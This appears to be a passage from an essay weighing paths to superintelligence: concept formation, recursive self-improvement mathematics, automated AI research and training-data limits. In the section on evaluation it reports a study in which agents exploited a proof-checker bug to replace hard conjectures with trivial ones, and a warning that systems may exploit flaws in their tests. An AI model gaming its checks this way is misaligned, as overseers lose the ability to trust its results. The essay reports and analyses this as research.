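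Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry provides better evidence. In 2024 it solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best previous program had solved 10. A symbolic program worked out what followed from the facts it had, and whenever it got stuck, a language model suggested a new point or line to add to the diagram. Symbols evidently helped at that stage, but in 2025 language models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by writing their proofs in ordinary language, without a symbolic program.

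Many current systems are already partly neurosymbolic, because a language model can write a program, run it and read the result, or send a proof to a checker that inspects every line. These tools give the model exact arithmetic and strict logic without changing how the network works. Cao wants symbols to be part of how the system forms ideas, but so far there is little evidence that this is necessary.

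### Lerchner's abstraction barrier

Cao's deeper worry is that language models only recombine ideas people have already had. Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind has developed a similar worry into a hypothesis that Genewein and colleagues, including Lerchner, call the abstraction barrier. People spent centuries observing the world, inventing concepts such as "force" and "cause", and testing them. A language model inherits the finished concepts. According to the hypothesis, it may then become extremely fast and knowledgeable without ever being able to form a fundamentally new one.

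Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose a modern model were trained on as many tokens as today, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right about the result, but it would prove little about machines in particular. A brilliant person who had read the same books in 1650 wouldn't have arrived at general relativity either. People needed more than two centuries, new instruments and a long series of experiments. A fair test would have to let the machine run experiments too and compare it with a scientific community over a long period.

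Lerchner also gives a philosophical reason for the barrier. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), he argues that a physical process counts as computing with symbols only if some experiencing agent has divided the physical world into meaningful states. The paper is about whether machines can be conscious. Even if he is right, a machine could produce a new concept that people find meaningful and useful.

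AlphaZero may already have discovered new concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, found patterns in its internal activity that didn't match the way people play chess, and picked out positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters who studied these positions became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar ones. This is evidence against the claim that computation alone can't discover new concepts. Lerchner could reply that people had already invented the pieces, the board and the rules, so AlphaZero didn't have to divide up the world itself.

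Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, grants that AI has mastered finding patterns in data and is quickly mastering formal proof, but says that it has no mechanism for inventing an explanation when data are scarce. His example is general relativity, which Einstein developed with very few observations to guide him. This is a position paper, and the example shows what a machine would have to do, but not that current machines can't do it.

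*Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) describes a direct test by Zeng and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 didn't arrive at the concept of zero by itself after learning from ordinary language, but picked it up quickly from a few examples. Since GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, the result is weak evidence about current ones. The paper also suggests that people invent abstractions partly because their memory is limited. Someone who can hold only a few things in mind needs a compact idea that covers many cases, while a machine can often work through the cases. If so, a larger machine would have less need to form new concepts.

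A model called talkie brings this thought experiment closer to a real experiment. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. *Introducing talkie*, its announcement, proposes testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. According to talkie-lm, the group's Hugging Face page, there is also a modern model with the same design and training computation, so comparing the two can separate the effect of the old texts from that of the model's size. By the usual rule of thumb, training talkie took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 25,000 times less than the estimate for Grok 4. If talkie failed to anticipate Turing, it might simply be too small. A success would be much more informative, provided no modern text had slipped into the training data.

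If the barrier is real, overcoming it would mean forming concepts from raw observations and testing them in the world. Genewein and colleagues point out that this would slow progress, because faster computers don't speed up chemical reactions or living things. They also think that large groups of AI systems might meet their definition of superintelligence even if each system stayed within human concepts, so overcoming the barrier might not be necessary.

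### Improving the present method or replacing it

Genewein and colleagues expect that even AGI will require some additions to pretraining, which could include continual learning, a much longer context or better training in making decisions. They leave open whether a paradigm shift will be necessary, by which they mean replacing the present method with a completely new architecture or way of training, such as networks that learn by reinforcement from the start.

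Many critics and defenders of scaling disagree less about this distinction than they seem to. Researchers added reinforcement learning, web search and long chains of reasoning to pretrained networks, and each addition supplied something critics had said was missing. World models could be added in the same way. Assran and colleagues connected their video encoder to a language model, and the combined system got the best results yet for a model of its size on several tests of answering questions about videos.

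The strongest reason to expect a replacement would be a fault inherent in learning from a fixed collection of data. Genewein and colleagues give several candidates, including confident false statements and a problem they call self-delusion. Suppose a model learns from records of doctors' prescriptions. The doctors knew things about their patients that the records leave out, so in the records a prescription is good evidence of a particular disease. When the model prescribes a drug itself, it may treat its own choice as evidence that the patient has the disease. More records of the same kind won't correct this, but acting and seeing the consequences might. Newer models have reduced all of these faults to some degree, which favours evolution over replacement, though nobody knows whether the improvement will continue.

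OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said in 2026 that he would bet there is another architecture to find. He expected it to be as big an improvement as the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was over earlier networks. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as an admission that scaling has failed, but the words he quotes only predict that a better design exists. That is compatible with the present design being good enough, only slower or more expensive. Altman also suggested using AI to help look for the new design, so even if people don't know what is missing, they might not have to find it by themselves.

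## The view that AI systems will do the remaining research themselves

Altman's suggestion leads to the view that if AI systems become good enough at AI research, they will find whatever superintelligence still needs and build it. Nobody would then have to know in advance whether that is more data, a better architecture or a new way of learning. The statistician I. J. Good made the classic version of this argument in 1965. He reasoned that a machine that outdid every person at intellectual work could also design better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

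Superintelligence doesn't strictly require automated research, because people might make the remaining discoveries themselves, only more slowly. Defenders of this view claim that automated research would be sufficient, given enough computers. Evidence that AI already speeds up research doesn't establish that claim, because each round of improvement must also produce enough extra research to make the next one possible, and the next one is usually harder.

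### The feedback loop

The loop starts with a model that helps researchers write code, plan experiments and analyse the results. With that help, they find better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. The next model is therefore more capable, or cheaper to run in large numbers, and contributes more to the following round.

To run the loop without people, developers would have to automate many different jobs. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists the theory of AI, programming, the engineering of large training runs, the search for new data and the safety checks. Some of these will take longer to automate than others. For example, a system that writes all of a company's code may still be unable to negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

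Optimists expect AI research to be one of the easier kinds of work to automate, because software can check much of the code and the experts who can judge the rest work at the companies building the AI. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, they think AI would develop a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's within months of automating its own research, and would then learn other occupations from mostly artificial data. But Byrnes says nobody has found such an algorithm yet, so the optimists are assuming that automated researchers can make conceptual breakthroughs as well as steady improvements.

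### Better designs, better data and division of labour

Genewein and colleagues describe three forms of recursive improvement and compare each with a way in which human intelligence developed.

Better designs are to AI systems what genetic evolution is to humans. An AI system can improve the code, the training method or the chips of its successors. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs, has already found faster ways to multiply matrices and improvements to chip circuits. Human genes change over many generations, but developers can change an AI system's code at any time, so design changes could matter far more for machines than genetic changes have for people since our species appeared.

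Better data corresponds to culture, in which a proof or a software tool saves everyone who reuses it the effort of producing it again. AlphaZero improved through better data, without any change to its design. Its network suggested moves, a search through possible continuations found better ones, and training taught the network to suggest those directly, so the next search started from better suggestions. A language model could similarly think at length about a problem and then train on its best answers. Genewein and colleagues consider it plausible that developers are already using this method.

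Division of labour corresponds to cooperation. Access to physics books would not have been enough for Einstein to develop general relativity if he had also needed to grow his own food. Specialists do the same work with fewer resources, so a group can support more members and narrower specialities. There is little evidence for division of labour in AI so far. Today's groups of agents often consist of one general model given different instructions, and they gain more from working in parallel than from specialising.

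### Why copies matter

Training a human researcher takes years, but a company can start another copy of a trained model as soon as it has a free computer. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought said that perhaps only a few dozen top researchers are responsible for the biggest innovations in AI today. A company with a model as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies of it.

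Copies can also pool what they learn. Each could calculate how its experience should change its weights, and all could then apply the average change. Human organisations need layers of management because one person can talk to only a few others, but an AI manager could communicate directly with every member of a huge group.

A rough calculation shows why Genewein and colleagues would count millions of fast copies as a superintelligence. Their definition requires a superintelligence to outperform a group about the size of 50,000 experts working for ten years, who would do 500,000 years of work in total. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do the same amount of work in 18 days. They might not achieve as much, because some problems have to be solved one step at a time and human groups benefit from members who think differently. It is not yet known whether copies of one model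 can supply that variety.

### A loop that compounds and a loop that fades

Adding researchers speeds up progress only if their output grows faster than the difficulty of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a mathematical condition.

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to reach the same capability. Let R be research effort, which combines the work of people, AI systems and experiments. Suppose each unit of R adds 1 to A, however large A already is. Raising A from 1 to 2 then takes one unit and raising it from 2 to 4 takes two, so each doubling takes twice as much effort as the one before.

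Better algorithms also make better AI researchers, so let R grow in proportion to Aˢ, where s is the strength of the loop. Each time A doubles, research effort grows by a factor of 2ˢ. This gives

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2 / 2ˢ

If s is 1.5, effort grows 2.83-fold while the work doubles, so the next doubling takes 29% less time. If s is 0.5, effort grows only 1.41-fold, and the next doubling takes 41% longer. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year and the numbers of people and chips stay the same.

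| Doubling | Fading loop (s = 0.5) | Steady loop (s = 1) | Compounding loop (s = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 17 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 34 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 48 | 12 | 3 |

In the compounding case, the doubling times never add up to more than 41 months, however many doublings follow. Taken literally, this means efficiency becomes infinite within that time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains why that is harder to achieve than such models suggest. The time for one trip around the loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero, but training a model always takes some time. Growth could still be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

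When Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" occur, he ignored the possibility that self-improvement has diminishing returns. A blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy gives an example in which a machine improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. A machine with an intelligence of 10,000 on some scale would then improve only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of 100, and its intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly.

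A feedback loop can also speed up progress for a while and then weaken. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by just under half. Progress then stalls until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think such spurts are likely, because AI will help with some parts of training much more than others.

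### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's present strength starting from rough figures, which suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. Effort has therefore had to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady, as in the simple model. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, where doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort, so each point must add about 15%.

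There is almost no direct evidence on how much a point adds. In a survey by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, its engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI coding tools had no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes s about 0.56. If the numbers of people and chips stayed the same, each doubling of efficiency would take about 35% longer than the last.

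Even that is probably too generous, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains imply that the loop is 3.5 to 7 times too weak to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) similarly concluded that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger.

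These averages may hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think each point now adds more than it used to, because the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The estimate also leaves out a slower feedback loop, in which companies earn more from better models and spend the money on more chips.

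Forecasts also differ widely. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while forecasters with strong records gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Each system could then build the next, but the improvements could still shrink with each generation.

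### What companies report and what outsiders have found

Most of the evidence that AI is taking over research comes from companies that sell AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Even when Claude "led," it worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic also says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company's main constraint is now how fast people can review that code.

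OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI measured this itself. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

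In a less encouraging independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that AI has mastered the engineering sooner than the judgement that research requires.

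That judgement may be improving. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with people's and found that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. This is another self-reported figure, and a single decision is much easier than a whole research project.

A newer METR report on Anthropic provides the strongest evidence that the loop is already speeding up progress. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration in late 2025, and as guessing that AI may be responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Naam had seen no sign of acceleration, but the two findings are hard to compare because METR used unpublished data and Anthropic's internal measure of capability, so outsiders can't check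 its result.

### Diminishing returns to more agents

Naam also questions how much large numbers of agents would add, because token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. If output grows as a power of the input, these figures give an exponent of about 0.1, so doubling the output takes about a thousand times the input. The number of experiments is an imperfect measure of output, since some of the tokens may have gone into designing better experiments. Still, heavy use of AI doesn't necessarily lead to much more research.

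Naam's second article is about groups of agents that work in parallel. Such groups can get through many separate problems faster, but he finds that adding agents helps much less with harder problems. In the clearest experiments with larger groups, each tenfold increase in agents brought the same gain as the one before, or sometimes a smaller one. Models that predict an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains from added labour. In an illustrative model by Eth and Davidson, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

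These assumptions matter for the usual reply to the claim that research keeps getting harder. Genewein and colleagues note that the 18-fold increase in chip researchers since the 1970s would be easy to match with AI researchers. A company could run 18 times as many within hours by taking computers from other work, and after about 15 months of growth in effective compute it could do so at the original cost. If output grows in proportion to the number of researchers, this more than makes up for the extra difficulty. But if output grows as the number of researchers to the power of 0.1, 18 times as many would produce only about a third more.

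Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that this kind of friction will increase, because adding agents and computing also adds repetition and waste. Defenders of the view can reply that Naam's evidence comes from present models, and that a group of more capable agents may divide a problem better. OpenAI's proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, or roughly a century of continuous work for one agent. The proof shows that a large group of agents can solve an extremely hard problem, but it doesn't show how many of the 10,000 agents were needed.

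The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, as summarised by Noahpinion, thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI has recently become so good at, because both contain many improvements that nobody has yet had the patience to find. If he is right, persistence could take automated research a long way before it needed a conceptual breakthrough. One important difference is that software can check a formal proof quickly, while testing a new training method usually means training a model with it.

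### Waiting for experiments

If a researcher spends one week developing an idea and three weeks testing it, an AI system that thinks a hundred times faster but takes as long to test it would cut the total from four weeks to just over three. Research would speed up by only a third. The part of a process that is not sped up limits the benefit of speeding up the rest, a principle known as Amdahl's law.

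Experiments already take up most of the computing that developers use for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully and need fewer of them, but nobody has measured how many fewer. Whitfill and Wu studied how easily labour can replace experimental computing and got no clear answer.

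Better algorithms may also depend on larger computers. According to a study by Gundlach and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the largest networks but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best ideas help only at large scale, discovering many of them quickly would achieve little until developers had built more computers. But researchers may have found ideas suited to large networks because they expected computing power to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for different ideas.

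Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, say that experts disagree wildly about how much AI progress would accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing this directly by having a company give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. They admit that this would be expensive, but suggest that replacing the extra staff with AI labour could reduce the cost.

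New hardware takes longer still. AI can design a chip quickly, but a factory has to make it, and faster design doesn't speed up manufacturing.

### The evaluation problem

In each round of automated research, a person or a program has to decide which changes to keep. If most of the proposed changes are bad, even a good test can pass more bad changes than good ones. Suppose that one change in a thousand is a real improvement, and that the test passes every good change but also 1% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, it will pass 100 good changes and about 1,000 bad ones. Adding more automated researchers would increase both numbers without improving the ratio.

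Go programs can still be tested reliably above human level because they can play each other, but there is no such test for a research plan or a medical theory. Experts can judge human-level work, but they can't reliably judge work beyond their own level, or review millions of proposals. Genewein and colleagues warn that recursive improvement may therefore stall, or that systems may learn to exploit flaws in how they are tested.

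In one study, a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. The researchers concluded that giving such agents a way to punish cheats or call in a person could have contained the problem. Even so, the objectors would help only with cheating they could recognise.

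AI could also help create new tests, for example with one system setting problems for another to solve. But nobody knows how to combine such tests into a measure of general intelligence above the human level. Developers could instead judge a system by its contribution to science, but they might wait years for a result.

The loop will probably work best where results are quick and easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could accelerate in programming, mathematics and the optimisation of its own training while improving much more slowly in other work. That would fall short of superintelligence, which has to excel at virtually everything. A narrow system might still overcome this limit by discovering an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps updating a model's weights during use. Without such a discovery, AI's progress in most occupations would continue to depend on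 data about how people do the work.

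## Whether enough training data exists or can be made

Text is the easiest kind of training data to count. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, estimated how much text people have published on the web and when language models would use it up. In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues published a revised estimate that models will use up this text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

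### How much usable text there is

The estimate starts with the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 = about 440 trillion tokens.

All three inputs are uncertain. Allowing for this, Villalobos and colleagues give a middle estimate of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of that text is too poor to be worth training on. Based on filtering experiments, they think developers could use between 10% and 40% of the total without making their models much worse. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, which the researchers treat as equivalent to having two to five times as much.

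With middling values for both adjustments, the estimate is 510 trillion × 20% × 3, or about 306 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, gives 300 trillion, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This "effective" stock includes the benefit of repetition. Counted once, the usable text is only about 100 trillion tokens.

The team originally forecast that good text would run out by 2024. It had assumed that about half of a good dataset had to come from books, scientific papers and similar collections, which limited the stock to about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than such collections, and that repeating text did little harm. The team moved the expected date to 2028 because developers had learned to use more of what people had already written. Developers could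 learn to use still more, so 300 trillion tokens is better read as an estimate for current methods than as a fixed limit.

### When demand would meet supply

The largest published training sets of 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, while the stock of web text grows by at most 10% a year. Growing 2.4-fold a year, a training set of 10 trillion tokens would reach about 330 trillion in four years, which is why the middle forecast is 2028.

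Later figures fit this trend. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, some of them generated by other models. Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Grok 4 would correspond to 41 trillion tokens at twenty tokens per parameter, or fewer if much of the computation went into reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, finds slightly faster growth of 2.7-fold a year and still predicts that training runs will reach the limit before 2030.

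Developers commonly train smaller networks on more text. With five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, the same amount of computation uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, so the stock runs out about a year earlier.

Developers could still make progress after that date by enlarging the network while the text stayed the same. Epoch AI calculates that this could improve models by as much as an up to hundredfold increase in well-balanced computation would, before the gains level off. The corrected scaling formula gives a data penalty of only 0.011 for 300 trillion tokens, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla. More text could then reduce the average error only slightly, though Branwen would say that this remaining error matters most.

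### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), some of them on the same text repeated over a thousand times. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 44 billion tokens four times, and an identical model was trained on 178 billion different tokens once. The error was only 0.5% higher for the model trained on repeated text.

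With more passes, each repetition is worth less. The team described this with the formula

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of new text that would be as useful as the repeated text and the first pass combined. R\* sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and the experiments gave an estimate of about 15. The table applies the formula to 100 trillion usable tokens.

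| Passes | Tokens processed (trillions) | Equivalent new text (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 400 | 372 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,048 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 1,489 |
| No limit | No limit | 1,600 |

The team's longest runs processed 900 billion tokens, so the table extends the formula far beyond the evidence. More recent experiments also suggest that the formula overestimates the value of repeated text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each run on repeated text with runs of the same network on new text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. But at twenty tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth half as much as a new one after about five passes, and even at 300 tokens per parameter this took only about ten. Muennighoff's formula predicts about 25.

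Larger networks also tolerated less repetition when the amount of text stayed fixed. With a billion different tokens, a network of 127 million parameters did best after about 15 passes through them, but one with two billion parameters did best after four. Training beyond those points made the predictions worse, because the networks increasingly fitted the details of text they had already seen. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen this, but their formula can't represent it because D′ never falls.

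This weakens the case that computation can replace data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* calls computation effectively unbounded and data the true limit, because web text grows roughly linearly while computing grows exponentially. Chai and Xiong's results suggest that a developer with unlimited computing and a fixed amount of text would soon have no use for most of the computing. However, they tested only small networks and one training recipe, and they cite other work that got more out of the same text by using stronger safeguards against memorising or by combining several networks. Still, the forecast for 2028 already includes a gain of two to five times from repetition, so repetition can't postpone the date by much more.

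### Text written by models

Models could easily write enough text. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. It is unclear whether a model trained on such text can learn anything that the model that wrote it hadn't already learned.

Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model only on text produced by the one before it. The text became less varied and less realistic, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval churches led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Gerstgrasser and colleagues then found that models got steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data.

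A much simpler "model" shows why. It measures the average and spread of 100 numbers, then produces 100 new numbers to match. A sample contains few extreme values, so it tends to understate the spread of its source. For a sample of 100 numbers from a bell curve, the variance, a standard measure of spread, is 1% too low on average. If each generation learns only from the one before, these losses compound, and after 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the original. With more generations it approaches zero. But if each generation learns from all the earlier numbers, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original, because the original numbers remain in the collection and each new batch is a smaller share of it.

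Developers who keep their human text therefore have little reason to fear this kind of decline. But a model that trains on everything it writes improves little, because it mostly learns to do what it already does. It can improve if something selects the better answers. For example, if a model solves 30% of a set of problems and a program discards the wrong solutions, the next model trains only on correct answers. The program has supplied information that the first model didn't reliably have. This may be why, as Villalobos and colleagues report, training on generated data has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where answers are easy to check.

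### Pictures, video and private messages

Developers can also train models on images, video and sound. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. By convention, they count each second of video as 30 tokens, which makes the total about 1.4 million years of video. Nobody knows how many seconds of video a model needs to learn as much as it would from a page of text. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, Epoch AI expects images, video and sound to triple the available data, but in a later report it says they might increase it tenfold or more.

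If training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, even a large new source of data won't postpone the limit for long. Three times as much data would add about 15 months, and ten times as much would add just over two and a half years. Private messages and closed platforms such as Facebook hold perhaps another two quadrillion tokens, which Villalobos and colleagues say would add a year and a half. But training on them would seriously violate people's privacy, and the data belong to several competing companies. Paying people to write more would hardly help. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

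The kind of data may matter more than the amount. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing computer code into the training text could be as useful as doubling the amount of text, even for tasks that involved only ordinary language. Video shows how objects move and how people use their hands, which text describes poorly, so training on video could fill gaps left by text even if it does little to improve a model's writing.

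### How AlphaZero made its own data

AlphaZero could learn without human games because its search found better moves than its network first suggested. For each board position, the network produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move in training, the program tried 800 continuations. It explored moves that the network rated highly or that had turned out well so far, and used the network's estimates to judge the positions they led to.

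The search then set the targets for training. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% but the search spent 400 of its 800 continuations on it, the target for that move became 50%. At the end of the game, the network also learned from the result. If it had rated a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the target was 1 and the squared error was (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. After four hours of this training, the program played chess at a superhuman level.

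The results of the games corrected the network's mistakes. The search relied on the network's own estimates, so if the network overrated a certain kind of position, the search would steer towards it, and training on the search alone would reinforce the error. But the program would then lose games from those positions, and training on the losses would lower the estimate. Because every game had a clear result, the program could correct millions of such mistakes in a few hours.

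Playing against itself also gave AlphaZero an opponent at its own level. The result of a game that either side might win can provide up to one bit of information. If one side wins 99% of the time, the result provides only 0.08 bits on average, because it is almost always the expected one. A beginner who played only the world champion would learn very little from the results.

Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome the shortage of good data relatively smoothly by training on what systems experience in simulations and the real world. AlphaZero supports this only for tasks that a computer can simulate exactly and whose result it can determine.

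### Building tasks with checkable answers

Training environments extend AlphaZero's approach to other work. An environment consists of a task, the tools to do it and an automatic check. For example, it might contain a software project with a bug and tests that pass only when the bug is fixed. A model can practise the task thousands of times through reinforcement learning.

A model can generate large amounts of reasoning data from a small set of human-provided problems and answers. According to Epoch AI, the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 model used tens of millions of tokens of problems and answers from people, and the model generated trillions of tokens while working on them, or roughly a hundred thousand for every human one. However, R1 had first learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary text.

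Someone still has to build the environments. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites an account by Mechanize, a company that sells them, in which one engineer spends a week on each environment to correct a single weakness observed in a leading model. If that week costs $5,000, a billion dollars buys 200,000 environments. The publication *Transformer* reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, so they can afford many environments.

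Finding people who can build good environments is harder. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs makes environments for several leading developers, told Transformer that his work depends on scarce experts. For example, to train models to resist hidden instructions in web pages and documents, he needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems. He warned that expanding too quickly would just produce "slop".

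Each task's difficulty also has to suit the model. If a model fails all eight of its attempts at a problem, or succeeds at all eight, every attempt earns the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce. Developers must therefore supply harder tasks as models improve. The checks have to be accurate too. Reed points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems.

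### Work that nobody has recorded

Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that most work offers models nothing comparable to practise on. Programming is unusual because the text people put on the internet is the work itself. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of what people did at each step. A model might predict every word of a president's biography and still be unable to win an election. Reed compares learning from such material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

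He asks readers to imagine how well models would program if the internet had never existed. He guesses that teaching them would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and says we are in that position now for most other kinds of work. A more efficient learner wouldn't solve the problem, because it still couldn't learn from data that nobody has recorded.

Reed uses the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to illustrate how long recording could take. He told Transformer that if every employee wore a camera, described what they were doing and answered the AI's questions, developers would need months of these recordings to begin, their first attempt would fail, and learning to use such unfamiliar data would take more time. Such delays could postpone superintelligence by several years. Running a company is even harder to record, because a decision may take years to show its effects and nobody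 can replay those years with a different decision.

He also thinks simulation can't fill every gap. Whether customers will want a new product depends on choices they haven't made yet, so a simulation can't supply the answer. He concludes that AI systems will have to learn most occupations by doing them in the real economy. He doesn't rule out superintelligence, but thinks it can't develop quickly inside an isolated data centre.

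Reed's account of what the internet lacks is convincing, but his evidence that skills don't spread from one kind of task to another is weaker. It consists mainly of Mechanize's description of its business and the lack of a public demonstration that skills do spread. Mechanize sells environments one at a time, so it has a reason to say that models need a separate one for each kind of task, and AI companies don't publish everything they know about which skills transfer.

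### Would a better learner still need the recordings?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the most detailed reply. It accepts that a trained network transfers badly to new kinds of task, but argues that learning algorithms transfer well. The algorithm that taught a network chess can also teach Go, even though the chess network itself can't play Go. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, the human brain can learn string theory, although it evolved among hunter-gatherers.

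On this view, automated researchers could develop an efficient learning algorithm on programming and mathematics, then test how well it learns online games, accounting software and confusing government computer systems. An algorithm that learned all of these well could probably learn ordinary jobs too, and would need only about as much experience of each job as a person does. If a thousand people in every occupation recorded their work for four months, the AI would have more than 300 years of experience in each.

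The examples of transfer are real, but the conclusion goes beyond them. AlphaZero's algorithm transferred between chess and Go, which both have exact rules, instant results and an unlimited supply of games. Reed asks how researchers in a data centre would know which algorithm is better at learning to run a company if they had no companies to test it on. Forethought replies that they would have access to some real tasks and could pay people and businesses for more. That seems right for work that produces results in days or weeks.

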